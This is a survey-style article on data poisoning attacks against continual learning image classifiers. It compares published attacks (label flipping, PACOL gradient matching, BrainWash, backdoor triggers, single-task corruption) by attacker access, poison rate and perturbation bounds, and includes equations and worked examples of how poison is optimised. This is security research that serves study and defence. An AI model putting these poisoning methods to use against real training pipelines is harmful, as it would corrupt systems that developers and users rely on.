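# Data poisoning attacks on continual learning: how threat models differ by data access and model access

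## What is continual learning, and what does it mean to poison it?

Continual learning trains a machine learning model on data that arrives in sequence and changes over time, aiming to add new learning without erasing the old. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to damage the resulting model. Continual learners are vulnerable to poisoning because they keep taking in new data, often from sources their developers do not control, and usually cannot return to the old data. An attacker who alters one part of the data stream can therefore damage what the model learned from another. Published attacks differ widely in their threat models, which are assumptions about what the attacker can see and change.

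In the standard set-up, the data comes in blocks called tasks. The developer trains a model on task 1, discards the data, trains the same model on task 2, discards that data too, and so on. The main thing that carries over from one task to the next is the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020) counts the loss of access to old data among the most important constraints in the field. Developers discard old data because storage is finite, privacy rules may forbid keeping it, and retraining on everything takes a great deal of computing. Even so, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), practitioners in industry tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, which avoids the risks peculiar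 to continual learning.

### Forgetting and the three scenarios

Training a network on a second task alone usually ruins its performance on the first. Each training step changes the weights to reduce error on the new data, and nothing in plain training keeps them near the values that worked for the old data. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 demonstrated this effect, since called catastrophic forgetting, although some researchers in the 1980s had expected the many small weight changes to cancel out. The same network learns both tasks when trained on a mix of their data, so a lack of capacity is not the cause. Forgetting is measured as the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks after training on later ones.

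A developer could prevent all forgetting by freezing the model's weights, but the model would then learn nothing new. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between stability, the retention of old tasks, and plasticity, the capacity to learn new ones. Most published attacks target stability, but *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) targets plasticity, using poisoned data that keeps a model from properly learning the current task or a later one.

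Two benchmarks recur in this literature, both built from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST divides the digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). Permuted MNIST uses all ten digits in every task but scrambles the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. The difficulty of both benchmarks depends on what the model has to work out at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three scenarios on that basis.

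In task-incremental learning, the model receives the task's identity along with the image. On split MNIST it then only has to choose between two digits, such as 0 and 1, and on permuted MNIST it has to identify the digit given the scramble. In domain-incremental learning, the model does not receive the task's identity but does not have to infer it either. On split MNIST it has to decide whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which amounts to even or odd, and on permuted MNIST it only has to identify the digit. In class-incremental learning, the hardest of the three, the model must choose among everything it has learned so far without receiving the task's identity. On split MNIST it has to choose among ten digits, and on permuted MNIST it has to identify both the digit and the scramble.

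### The methods under attack

The method that attackers have studied most closely is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It is a regularization-based method: it adds to the training objective a penalty on changes to weights that mattered for old tasks. When a model that has learned task A moves on to task B, EWC minimizes

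L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the ordinary error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how much the network's output on task A would change if weight i moved slightly. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights each move by 0.5. If one has F = 10 and the other F = 0.1, the first move adds 1.25 to the loss and the second adds 0.0125, so training on task B will mostly change the second weight. A uniform penalty does not work nearly as well. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried one on permuted MNIST, the network retained more of the first task but had too little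 freedom to learn the second. For a third task, the developer adds another penalty or merges the two penalties into one.

EWC keeps no old data. It retains information about task A only in the old weights and the F values, and the developer computes both from task A's data, including any poisoned examples.

Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same kind of penalty but estimates each weight's importance during training. Learning without forgetting (LwF) runs the new task's images through a copy of the old model and trains the new model to keep giving similar outputs on them. This creates a specific vulnerability, because an attacker who alters the new images also alters the inputs used to preserve the old behaviour.

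Replay methods mix old data, or imitations of it, into the training on each new task. In generative replay, a second network learns to produce imitations of past images, and a copy of the old classifier labels them. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) gives the usual weighting, in which the new task's data counts for 1/τ of the objective at task number τ and the imitations count for the rest. By the fifth task, the new data has a fifth of the weight. Exemplar replay instead stores a limited number of real old examples. iCaRL, a well-known version, also uses these examples to classify a new image, by choosing the class whose stored examples are closest to it on average.

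Van de Ven and Tolias compared these methods on split MNIST. The figures are average accuracy (%) over all five tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| SI | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
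| iCaRL (2,000 stored images) | – | – | 94.6 |
| All data together | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

Attack results need to be read against these baselines. A model that recognizes only the last two digits scores 20% in the class-incremental column, so an attack on the old tasks of an EWC model there can do almost no further damage. Van de Ven and Tolias got their good task-incremental scores from EWC only by using values of λ several orders of magnitude above those that researchers typically try. On harder data, the way a developer computes F also affects the score. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports results on a split version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. EWC scored 84.9% with the exact calculation and 83.4% with the shortcut in popular software libraries, compared with 69.5% without EWC. Two papers that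 both report attacks "against EWC" may therefore have tested different defences.

### Measuring forgetting

The usual measure comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After each task the experimenter tests the model on every task and records R(i, j), the accuracy on task j after training on task i. With T tasks, backward transfer is

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (R(T, i) − R(i, i)), summed over i from 1 to T − 1

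Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, measured for each task from when the model finished learning it to the end of the sequence. Forgetting is the negative of backward transfer. The next table gives an invented example with three tasks. Its last two rows are alternative endings, one with clean data in task 3 and one in which an attacker has altered task 3 to lower accuracy on task 1.

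| Accuracy (%) after training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 98 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 90 | 97 | – |
| Task 3, clean | 80 | 91 | 96 |
| Task 3, poisoned | 40 | 90 | 96 |

In the clean run, backward transfer is ((80 − 98) + (91 − 97)) / 2 = −12, so the model lost 12 points per task on average to forgetting. In the poisoned run, it is ((40 − 98) + (90 − 97)) / 2 = −32.5. The attack accounts for only 20.5 of those 32.5 points, because the model would have lost the other 12 without it. Nearly all of the attack's damage was to task 1, which the average doesn't show.

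Backward transfer can fail to reveal an attack on plasticity. Suppose poison in task 2 limits the model to 60% accuracy on that task, and this falls to 58% by the end of training, while tasks 1 and 3 finish as in the clean run. Backward transfer is then −10, better than the clean run's −12, even though average final accuracy has dropped from 89% to 78%. Detecting this damage requires checking R(i, i), the accuracy on each task just after the model has learned it.

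Backward transfer can be strongly negative even without an attacker. On a 20-task benchmark of rotated MNIST digits, with five passes over each task, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured −40 points for plain training and −11 for EWC.

### What poisoning is

Poisoning attacks predate their use against continual learning, and the same general terms apply. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts the attacks by aim. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy in general. Targeted poisoning causes errors on particular inputs chosen by the attacker. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to associate a trigger, which is a pattern in the input, with a class the attacker chooses. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Umer and colleagues, for instance, used a grey square three pixels wide in the corner of an MNIST digit as the trigger.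 According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025), backdoor attacks are the only poisoning attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data.

In continual learning, the attacker often targets a whole task. Liu and Ditzler, for example, aim to make a model forget one earlier task while its accuracy on the others seems unaffected. The target task is the one whose accuracy the attacker wants to lower, and the poisoned task is the one whose training data the attacker alters. These can be different tasks, as in the worked table, where the target is task 1 and the poisoned task is task 3.

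Poison also differs in whether its labels are correct. Dirty-label poison pairs an example with the wrong label, as when Kluss and Bunzel labelled a handwritten 2 as a 9. They also tried keeping the label and replacing the image with a 9, which produces the same kind of mismatch. Clean-label poison alters the image but leaves it correctly labelled, which helps it get past a human checker. Attackers who want the change to be hard to see usually limit how much any pixel can change. This limit is called a perturbation bound and written ε. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 allows a change of up to a tenth of the range from black to white. Clean-label poison can still be conspicuous, as with a heavily blurred photograph of a truck labelled "truck".

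The poison rate is the share of examples altered, and it needs a stated denominator, such as one task or the whole stream. In a stream of five equal tasks, an attacker who alters every example in one task has poisoned 100% of that task and 20% of the stream. Altering 1% of one task poisons 0.2% of the stream.

### Why the order of the data matters

In ordinary joint training, the model sees all classes mixed together. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so if an attacker adds 100 zeros labelled as ones, the correctly labelled zeros outnumber them sixty to one and counteract their effect on the weights. If the attacker instead adds the same 100 images to task 3 of split MNIST, which otherwise contains only fours and fives, every zero in that task has the wrong label. The learner has discarded its earlier zeros, so only the EWC penalty or the replayed images, if there are any,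 counteract the poison. Liu and Ditzler report that label flipping did significantly more damage in continual learning than in offline training. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast for image corruption in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, where they poisoned the same classes under both regimes.

After the poisoned task ends, a method that guards against forgetting will also preserve what the model learned from the poison. Umer and colleagues make this point about EWC, which treats the weights that encode the attacker's association as important and resists later changes to them.

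Discarding old data also makes an attack harder for the developer to detect. Experimenters can fill in the whole accuracy table because they keep a test set for every task. A developer who has discarded the old data can measure accuracy on each task only as the model learns it, and in the worked table those figures are 98, 97 and 96 with or without the attack. Even the current task is hard to check because, as Pawlak and colleagues point out, developers usually hold back part of the incoming data as a validation set, so if the task is poisoned, the validation set is too.

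The defender also cannot rely on looking for data that seems out of place, since a new task is supposed to look different from the last. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse regularization-based methods on the assumption that attacker and defender both see only the current dataset. In their account, a sudden large change in the weights may come from a poisoned task or from a clean task undoing the effect of earlier poison. Attacks on plasticity add a further difficulty, because in some of Kluss and Bunzel's attacks the poison is in one task and the failure appears in the next, whose own data is clean.

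Stored examples restore some of what the learner lost. Pawlak and colleagues found that exemplar replay weakens their attack by making training more like joint training, but their set-up assumes that every stored example is clean, which they call unrealistic. Replay may not be enough against a better-informed attacker. Kluss and Bunzel report that three methods, including iCaRL and another method that replays stored examples, were highly vulnerable to their attacks on MNIST and split CIFAR-10.

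## How are the published attacks classified by data access and model access?

Pawlak and colleagues classify the published attacks by whether the attacker has data from one task or several, and whether the attacker can see the continually trained model. Their comparison covers their own attack and six earlier ones. It appeared in a July 2025 preprint, which was published in conference proceedings in 2026.

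Umer and colleagues plant a backdoor in later tasks so that a trigger causes errors on an earlier one. PACOL (Liu and Ditzler) makes a model forget a chosen task by slightly altering images in later tasks, an idea the pair began developing in a 2022 conference paper. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) has the same goal but uses more information about the victim. *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) poisons the network that imitates old data, so that it replays old images with wrong labels. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) alters one task to make the model forget all the earlier ones. In Pawlak and colleagues' own setting, single-task poisoning (STP), the attacker alters one task using ordinary image corruptions such as blur, and sees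 neither the model nor any other task.

Pawlak and colleagues record data access as "single" or "multiple" and model access as yes or no. As a grid, their entries look like this:

| | No access to the trained model | Access to the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Data from a single task | Kang and colleagues; Pawlak and colleagues (STP) | Abbasi and colleagues (BrainWash) |
| Data from multiple tasks | Umer and colleagues | Liu and Ditzler (PACOL and its 2022 forerunner); Han and colleagues |

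The original papers fully support some of these entries, but others are correct only under one interpretation of "access", which differs from row to row.

### Data access

An attacker may be able to read data from some tasks and alter data in others. Han and colleagues' attacker reads the training data of every task up to and including the newest, but alters only the newest. In their five-task experiments, it altered task 5's data to damage performance on task 1 or task 2. It used the target task's data to check that the poison was working, and data from the other old tasks to keep accuracy on those tasks steady. The label "multiple" therefore applies only to the tasks this attacker reads.

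The attack by Umer and colleagues has the same entry for a different reason. They tested three versions, all with task 1 as the target. In the "sustained" version the attacker poisons tasks 2 to 5, in the "short-term" version tasks 4 and 5, and in the "acute" version only task 5. No version uses training data from task 1, because the attacker makes the poison by tagging and mislabelling images from the current task. Judged by training data alone, the acute version belongs in the "single" row. On split MNIST, it did slightly more damage than the sustained version.

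The attack by Kang and colleagues is listed as "single", although the attacker poisons every task. It can alter part of each task's data only when that task arrives, so in one sense it has access to only one task at a time. But it also trains a surrogate classifier and a surrogate replay network for each task and keeps them all for later tasks. An attacker who started at task 4 without having read tasks 1 to 3 would have no surrogates for those earlier tasks.

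These two entries can't both be correct under one definition of "single". If "single" means one task at a time, Umer and colleagues' attacks are all single. If it means one task in total, Kang and colleagues' attack is multiple.

PACOL's attacker reads data from the target task, or a similar sample, and alters the data of two later tasks. BrainWash's attacker reads and alters only the newest task's data, and STP's attacker reads and alters data from only one task.

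Pawlak and colleagues also distinguish, in their text but not in the table, between access to data from previous tasks and access to data from future tasks. They put Umer and colleagues in the "future" group, but that attacker never reads a task before the learner reaches it. Although task 5 is in the future relative to task 1, it is the current task when the attack happens.

Kluss and Bunzel make the much stronger assumption that the attacker can access data from future tasks. One of their attacks replaces the images of one task with images from a task the model has not yet been trained on. Two others train a copy of the model on the upcoming task. Their label-swapping attack needs less, since the attacker only has to know the label of a class that will appear later.

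### Model access

An attacker's knowledge of a model can include its weights, its architecture, the continual learning algorithm, and any values the algorithm stores, such as the importance values in EWC. Attackers marked "yes" in this column know different combinations of these.

PACOL has three versions. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the model's weights but not the stored importance values or, against generative replay, the replay network. In the gray-box version, the attacker knows only the architecture, and in the black-box version, the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights. In the gray-box and black-box versions, the attacker trains a surrogate model on a sample of images from the target task, which need only be of the same kind as the victim's training images. PACOL therefore belongs on both sides of the grid, always in the lower row.

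Liu and Ditzler also tested plain label flipping, which adds mislabelled images from the target task to later tasks. It requires no model or optimization, and they report that it typically did more damage than PACOL but was easier to detect. The "yes" that Pawlak and colleagues give the paper applies to only one of its four attacks.

BrainWash requires access to the model's weights. It assumes that the victim uses a regularization-based method, but the attacker does not know which one or how strongly the victim sets the penalty, so the attacker simulates the victim's training as ordinary training with no penalty. Abbasi and colleagues tested the resulting poison against five methods. BrainWash also assumes that the model has a separate output layer for each task, which lets the attacker see how many classes each old task had.

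Han and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's algorithm as well as its weights, because the attacker's simulation of the victim's training includes the victim's own penalty term. For synaptic intelligence, one of the two methods they attack, the final weights do not contain the importance values, so a real attacker would also need the stored values or a way to re-create the training run.

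Kang and colleagues' "no" is correct in that their attacker doesn't have the victim's weights. Their main experiments are gray-box, however, because the surrogates closely follow the victim's architecture. In one test on split MNIST, the surrogate classifier had a different architecture from the victim's. The attacker also has to know that the victim uses generative replay, because the attack relies on the replay network to fail to reproduce the triggers while keeping the wrong labels.

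Data access and model access can also partly replace each other. BrainWash's attacker uses the model's weights to reconstruct rough approximations of old images it has never seen. The attackers in Kang and colleagues' work and in the weaker versions of PACOL instead use data to build a substitute for the model.

### Test inputs and the amount of poison

Umer and colleagues' attacker has to alter test images as well as training images. In their experiments, the attacker put the trigger on 10%, 25% or 50% of the test images from task 1. On test images without the trigger, accuracy on task 1 stayed within two points of the clean model's. Pawlak and colleagues mention this requirement in their text, but their table has no column for it. Such a column would distinguish the acute attack from STP. Both attackers poison one training task and see no weights, but only Umer and colleagues' attacker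 also needs access to the model's inputs after deployment. Kang and colleagues' attacker also plants triggers during training, but it aims to reduce accuracy on clean test images, so it needs no access at test time.

The grid also doesn't show how much data the attacker changes. STP assumes the least knowledge of any attack in the table and alters far more images than most. On split CIFAR-10 with five tasks, each task has 10,000 training images. The simplest STP attack, BASE, corrupts all the images of one task, and a variant called BAIT corrupts one of the task's two classes, or 5,000 images. PACOL poisons 1% to 5% of tasks 4 and 5, or 200 to 1,000 images in total. The STP attacker changes 5 to 50 times as many images as the PACOL attacker, who may know the weights.

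Strong results from STP therefore cannot show on their own that seeing the model adds little, because the STP attacker may compensate for not seeing it by poisoning more data. Similarly, the attackers in BrainWash and in Han and colleagues' paper both see the weights, but by default they also alter every image in the poisoned task, so the reported damage does not come from seeing the weights alone.

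The limits on each change also differ. Liu and Ditzler set ε to 0.1 against regularization-based methods and to about 0.06 against generative replay. Han and colleagues used 0.2, and Abbasi and colleagues 0.1 and 0.3. STP has no such bound, only five severity levels for each corruption. Kang and colleagues let each trigger change 5% of an image's pixels. Kluss and Bunzel's gradient-based attacks, which use the model's error signal to calculate each change, limit its Euclidean size to 6. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.11 for each colour value.

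Authors also use different denominators for the poison rate. In one experiment by Abbasi and colleagues, which split CIFAR-100 into five tasks, an "injection rate" of 20% means that the attacker altered every image in the last task. Liu and Ditzler's 5% is a share of each poisoned task and would be 2% of the whole stream.

The table below separates these kinds of access. It also includes the attacks of Kluss and Bunzel, who published after Pawlak and colleagues made their comparison. The figures in brackets are shares of the whole stream, assuming tasks of equal size.

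| Attack | Target task | Reads | Alters | Knows about the model | Alters test inputs | Share of each poisoned task (of stream) | Limit on each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP, Pawlak and colleagues, on split CIFAR-10 | All other tasks | Poisoned task | One task | Nothing | No | 50% or 100% (10% or 20%) | None; five severity levels |
| Umer and colleagues | 1 | Poisoned tasks | 2–5, 4–5 or 5 | Nothing | Yes | 1% (0.8%, 0.4% or 0.2%) | 3 × 3 pixel square; wrong label |
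| Kang and colleagues | Every task | Each task on arrival | Every task | Use of generative replay; usually architecture | No | 10%, 25% or 40% (same) | 5% of pixels; some wrong labels |
| Label flipping, Liu and Ditzler | 1 | 1 | 4–5 | Nothing | No | 1–5% (0.4–2%) | Image unchanged; wrong label |
| PACOL, black-box | 1 | Sample like 1; 4–5 | 4–5 | Nothing | No | 1–5% (0.4–2%) | ε = 0.06 or 0.1 |
| PACOL, gray-box | 1 | Sample like 1; 4–5 | 4–5 | Architecture | No | 1–5% (0.4–2%) | ε = 0.06 or 0.1 |
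| PACOL, white-box | 1 | 1; 4–5 | 4–5 | Weights | No | 1–5% (0.4–2%) | ε = 0.06 or 0.1 |
| BrainWash, Abbasi and colleagues | All earlier tasks | Last task | Last task | Weights | No | 100% by default (5% or 10%) | ε = 0.1 or 0.3 |
| Han and colleagues | 1 or 2 | 1–5 | 5 | Weights and algorithm | No | 100% (20%) | ε = 0.2 |
| Label or image exchange, Kluss and Bunzel | A later task | Poisoned task; a label or the images of a later task | One task | Nothing | No | 100% (10%) | None |
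| Gradient-based attacks, Kluss and Bunzel | Poisoned task or the next | Poisoned task; sometimes the next | One task | Weights and algorithm | No | Under 50% on average (under 5%) | Euclidean size 6 |

The attackers cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. BrainWash's attacker knows more about the model than the black-box PACOL attacker does, but less about old data. Umer and colleagues' acute attacker changes 0.2% of the training stream, the smallest share in the table, but is the only kind that must also alter test inputs.

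### The scenario entries

Pawlak and colleagues place their attack, STP, in the same cell of their grid as Kang and colleagues' attack. They describe STP as the first in that cell to consider class-incremental learning, a claim that depends on their listing Kang and colleagues' attack as task-incremental.

Kang and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. On split MNIST without replay, their model's accuracy on each old task fell to 0% once it moved on to a new one. They attribute this to the lack of overlap between the old and new labels. In task-incremental learning, a model that only had to choose between a 0 and a 1 would classify about half the images correctly by guessing. Van de Ven and Tolias also found that accuracy collapsed under plain training in the class-incremental scenario but not in the task-incremental one.

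If Kang and colleagues' experiments were class-incremental, the STP paper's claim to be first can hold only if "single" means one poisoned task in total. The STP attacker poisons only one task, while Kang and colleagues' attacker poisons all of them.

Pawlak and colleagues' classification of Han and colleagues' attack as task-incremental also looks doubtful. Without any attack, Han and colleagues' EWC model averaged 64.2% on split MNIST, which is almost exactly van de Ven and Tolias's figure for EWC in the domain-incremental scenario and far below their task-incremental figure. Liu and Ditzler call their own split benchmarks task-incremental, but they say that the model predicts classes without being given the task's identity, which is class-incremental learning in van de Ven and Tolias's terms. Mislabelling a scenario makes it easy to compare results with the wrong baseline.

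### General schemes and what a stream adds

Security researchers usually describe an attacker by its goal, knowledge and capability. The current general reference is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). According to the OECD's AI policy catalogue (2026), it covers these three attributes, the type of learning method, and the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack occurs. Pawlak and colleagues' two columns cover parts of knowledge and capability but not the goal.

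Attack goals in continual learning do not fit neatly into Cinà and colleagues' indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor categories. PACOL is indiscriminate within the target task, because any error there serves the attacker, but targeted across the stream of tasks, because the attacker wants the model to keep performing well on the others. Kang and colleagues use backdoor techniques to cause general forgetting.

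Kluss and Bunzel adapt the goal, knowledge and capability scheme to continual learning. They add future tasks to the attacker's possible goals, and assume the attacker knows at least the data of one task and one label from another. The attacker may control a whole dataset or only some of its examples. Pawlak and colleagues had already reported lower accuracy on tasks learned after the poisoned one, although Kluss and Bunzel present attacks on plasticity as new.

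They also label each attack by whether it is meant to damage stability or plasticity, but the results did not always match that aim. They designed one attack to damage stability by pulling the images of a new task towards the label of an old one, and it cut accuracy on the new task itself to near zero.

A stream of tasks mainly adds time to the general scheme. In offline training, the attacker can read or alter some share of a single dataset. In a stream, the attacker may have no access to a given task, may be able to read it, or may be able to both read and alter it. Five tasks therefore give 3⁵ = 243 patterns of access, which Pawlak and colleagues reduce to two.

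Attacks also differ in when they need model access, because the weights change with every task. PACOL's white-box attacker needs the weights from just before each task it poisons, so it must see the model twice to poison tasks 4 and 5, whereas BrainWash's attacker needs to see it only once. Kang and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons a task to cause later forgetting must commit to the poison before the later tasks exist, and so cannot calculate those tasks' effect directly.

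Two papers from 2026 classify the attacks by other criteria. One of them, *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani, 2026), studies an attacker who controls only which stored examples are replayed, and it classifies attacks by budget, visibility and impact. Budget combines the number of tasks the attacker can reach, the share of data it poisons and the size of each change. Visibility is how easily a defender could notice the attack, and impact is how much damage it does and how long the damage lasts. Under budget, the paper contrasts two recent backdoor attacks, one that needs access to a single task and one that must intervene in every task. The scheme covers the quantity of poison, which the two-column table omits, but has no heading for what the attacker knows about the model. *Amnesia* also wrongly lists PACOL as a backdoor attack, since PACOL uses no trigger at test time.

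Hu and Duan assume that the attacker always knows the current model and dataset, and they classify attacks by frequency, magnitude and pattern rather than by access. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the length of the stream, and infrequent if it stays below some fixed number. It is bounded if the permitted change to each poisoned task grows more slowly than the stream, and unbounded otherwise. It is shifted if the changes push the data in a consistent direction, such as by brightening every image, and non-shifted if they average out to zero.

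They use these categories to work out which attacks a regularization-based learner can provably withstand. Kang and colleagues' attack would count as frequent if it continued as the stream grew, and STP would count as infrequent. But frequency and magnitude here describe what happens as the number of tasks grows without limit, so an experiment with five or ten tasks is not enough to determine an attack's category.

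## What can an attacker do with both the model and data from earlier tasks?

An attacker who has the victim's weights and data from an old task can test their poison before using it, by training a copy of the model on altered data from the new task and measuring how much accuracy the copy loses on the old one. In 2022 and 2023, two groups published attacks that assume this access. Han and colleagues simulate the victim's training directly, while Liu and Ditzler's PACOL imitates the effect of mislabelled old examples. Both groups attacked small networks trained on small images, mostly of digits.

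### Simulating the victim's training

*Training Time Adversarial Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, 2022), a NeurIPS workshop paper, presented the first version of the simulation attack. The attacker starts with a copy of the victim from just before it trains on task 5, the newest task. A second network, the noise generator, alters the task 5 images. The attacker trains the copy on the altered images using the victim's own loss, then measures the copy's error on the target task and adjusts the generator to increase that error. The attacker repeats these steps as the copy trains on task 5, so the generator learns to produce noise that works throughout the victim's likely training path, not only at its start.

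To keep accuracy on the other old tasks steady, a distillation term penalizes the generator when the copy's outputs on those tasks drift from what they were. In outline, each round has two parts:

θ′ = θ − η ∇[L_new(x + g; θ) + P(θ)]

maximize over g: L_target(θ′) − β D_others(θ′)

Here θ is the copy's weights, η is the size of a training step, x is an image from the new task and g is the noise. P is the victim's penalty term, D measures the drift in outputs on the other old tasks, and β sets how strongly the attacker protects those tasks. The attacker adds no noise to images from the target task, so the noise affects that task only by changing how the training step updates the weights.

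On permuted MNIST with EWC, the attack cut accuracy on task 1 from 90% to 60%. Random noise cut it only to 87%, so nearly all the damage came from how the attack chose its noise. Han and colleagues found a much weaker effect on split MNIST, possibly in part because average accuracy without the attack was only 64.2%. If the benchmark was domain-incremental, guessing would score 50%, so average accuracy could fall only about 14 points before reaching chance.

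Altering every image in task 5 also takes far more poison than Liu and Ditzler's attacks use.

### Mislabelled examples from an old task

The simplest way to use old data is label flipping, in which the attacker adds mislabelled images from the target task to a later task's training data. As the model learns the later task, it also learns wrong answers for the old one.

Liu and Ditzler present this as a shortcut to a harder problem. Ideally, the attacker would choose the poison D_adv that solves

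maximize L_target(θ*), where θ* minimizes L(D_later ∪ D_adv)

Training gives the victim the weights θ* that best fit the poisoned data, and the attacker chooses the poison to make those weights perform as badly as possible on the target task. Solving this exactly would require retraining the victim for every candidate poison. Label flipping avoids this retraining because any weights that fit the wrong labels must do badly on similar images with correct labels.

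Li and Ditzler had already tested label flipping in 2022, in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (Li's name appears as Liu on PACOL). They used MNIST Fellowship, a sequence of three tasks that covers digits, then clothing, then Japanese characters, and added digits with flipped labels to the second and third tasks at a rate of 10%. With EWC, accuracy on the digits fell from 66.7% to 4.8%. On rotated MNIST, where each of five tasks shows the ten digits at a different angle, the same rate of flipping in tasks 2 to 5 cut EWC's accuracy on task 1 from 73.2% to 34.0%.

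In the 2023 experiments, Liu and Ditzler poisoned only tasks 4 and 5. Generative replay, which is meant to reinforce the correct answers to earlier tasks, was more vulnerable than the regularization-based methods. On rotated MNIST, a 1% rate of flipped examples in those two tasks cut accuracy on task 1 from 93.3% to 49.6% under generative replay, compared with a fall from 63.2% to 60.8% under EWC. The replay model's higher starting accuracy cannot fully explain its larger drop, because at a 5% rate it also finished lower, at 16.5% against EWC's 33.0%. The two experiments used different network designs, which may account for some of the gap. Another possible cause is that a copy of the old classifier labels the imitations, so once task 4 has corrupted that classifier, training on task 5 treats its mistakes as correct labels.

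### Imitating a flipped label with a correct one

Label flipping adds images from earlier tasks to the new task's training data, with labels that are visibly wrong. PACOL aims for the same effect using images from the new task that keep their correct labels. It relies on the fact that an example affects a network only through its gradient, the list of numbers that determines how far and in which direction each weight moves. If a correctly labelled new image has nearly the same gradient as a mislabelled old one, training on either changes the model in nearly the same way.

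The attacker therefore solves

minimize dist(∇L(x_adv, y_new), ∇L(x_old, y_flipped))

by adjusting the altered image x_adv, while keeping each pixel within ε of its original value. Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights. This technique is known as gradient matching. Liu and Ditzler measure the distance between gradients in two ways. For the MNIST benchmarks they use squared Euclidean distance, and for colour images they use cosine similarity, which compares only the gradients' directions.

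A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Its output is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss on an example with label y is ½(w·x − y)², so the gradient is (w·x − y)x. After the old task, the weights are w = (1, 0). The old example is x = (1, 0) with label 1, which the model gets exactly right. The new task's example is x = (0, 1), also with label 1. The next table shows the result of one training step of size 0.1 on each of three possible examples.

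| Training example | Label | Gradient | Weights after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean new example (0, 1) | 1 | (0, −1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Flipped old example (1, 0) | −1 | (2, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| Perturbed new example (−0.3, 1) | 1 | (0.39, −1.3) | (0.961, 0.13) |

The clean example does not change the old weight, so the model forgets nothing. The flipped example moves the old weight from 1 to 0.8. The perturbed example moves it only to 0.961, about a fifth as far, because most of its gradient still goes into learning the new task. The perturbation raises the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the flipped gradient from 0 to 0.29, where 1 would mean the same direction.

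The sign of the perturbation matters too. If the attacker had changed the new example to (0.3, 1), the old weight would have risen to 1.021 and the model would have retained the old task slightly better. Random noise shifts weights in both directions, so the shifts partly cancel out, which fits the small effect of random noise in Han and colleagues' experiment.

If training continues, flipping can reverse what this small model has learned, whereas perturbing can only erase it. Repeated training on the flipped example takes the old weight to −1, where the model gives the opposite of the right answer. Repeated training on the perturbed example together with the clean new one takes the weights towards (0, 1), where the model outputs 0 for the old example, halfway between the two labels.

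Real networks have far more weights and images have far more pixels, so many small changes can add up. But Liu and Ditzler derive the objective for a single training step with no penalty and no replay. The EWC penalty does not affect the first step, because it is zero until the weights have moved. It then pulls the weights back more strongly with each further step, which the objective does not take into account.

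To make the poison work beyond the first step, PACOL adjusts the images for 40 iterations, trains its copy of the model on the result, and starts again with the updated copy. It does this 10 times against regularization-based methods and 15 times against generative replay. The 2022 version calculates the flipped gradient once for each batch and adjusts the images for 240 iterations, without retraining its copy of the model in between. That takes about 1.8 seconds for 500 images on a graphics processor, which Li and Ditzler consider fast enough for use on a live stream.

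The 2022 results give a rough idea of how much accuracy falls as the attacker adds more poison with the same access. The attacker always had the weights and the target task's data, and ε was always 0.1. On MNIST Fellowship with EWC, accuracy on the first task was 66.7% without poison, 61.2% at a poison rate of 5% in each later task, 56.3% at 10% and 53.3% at 15%. Tripling the poison rate from 5% to 15% thus increased the drop in accuracy from about 6 points to about 13. The paper also tests a rate of 20%, but its figures for the first two tasks at that rate are identical to the last decimal for EWC and online EWC, a variant that keeps a single running penalty, probably because of a copying error.

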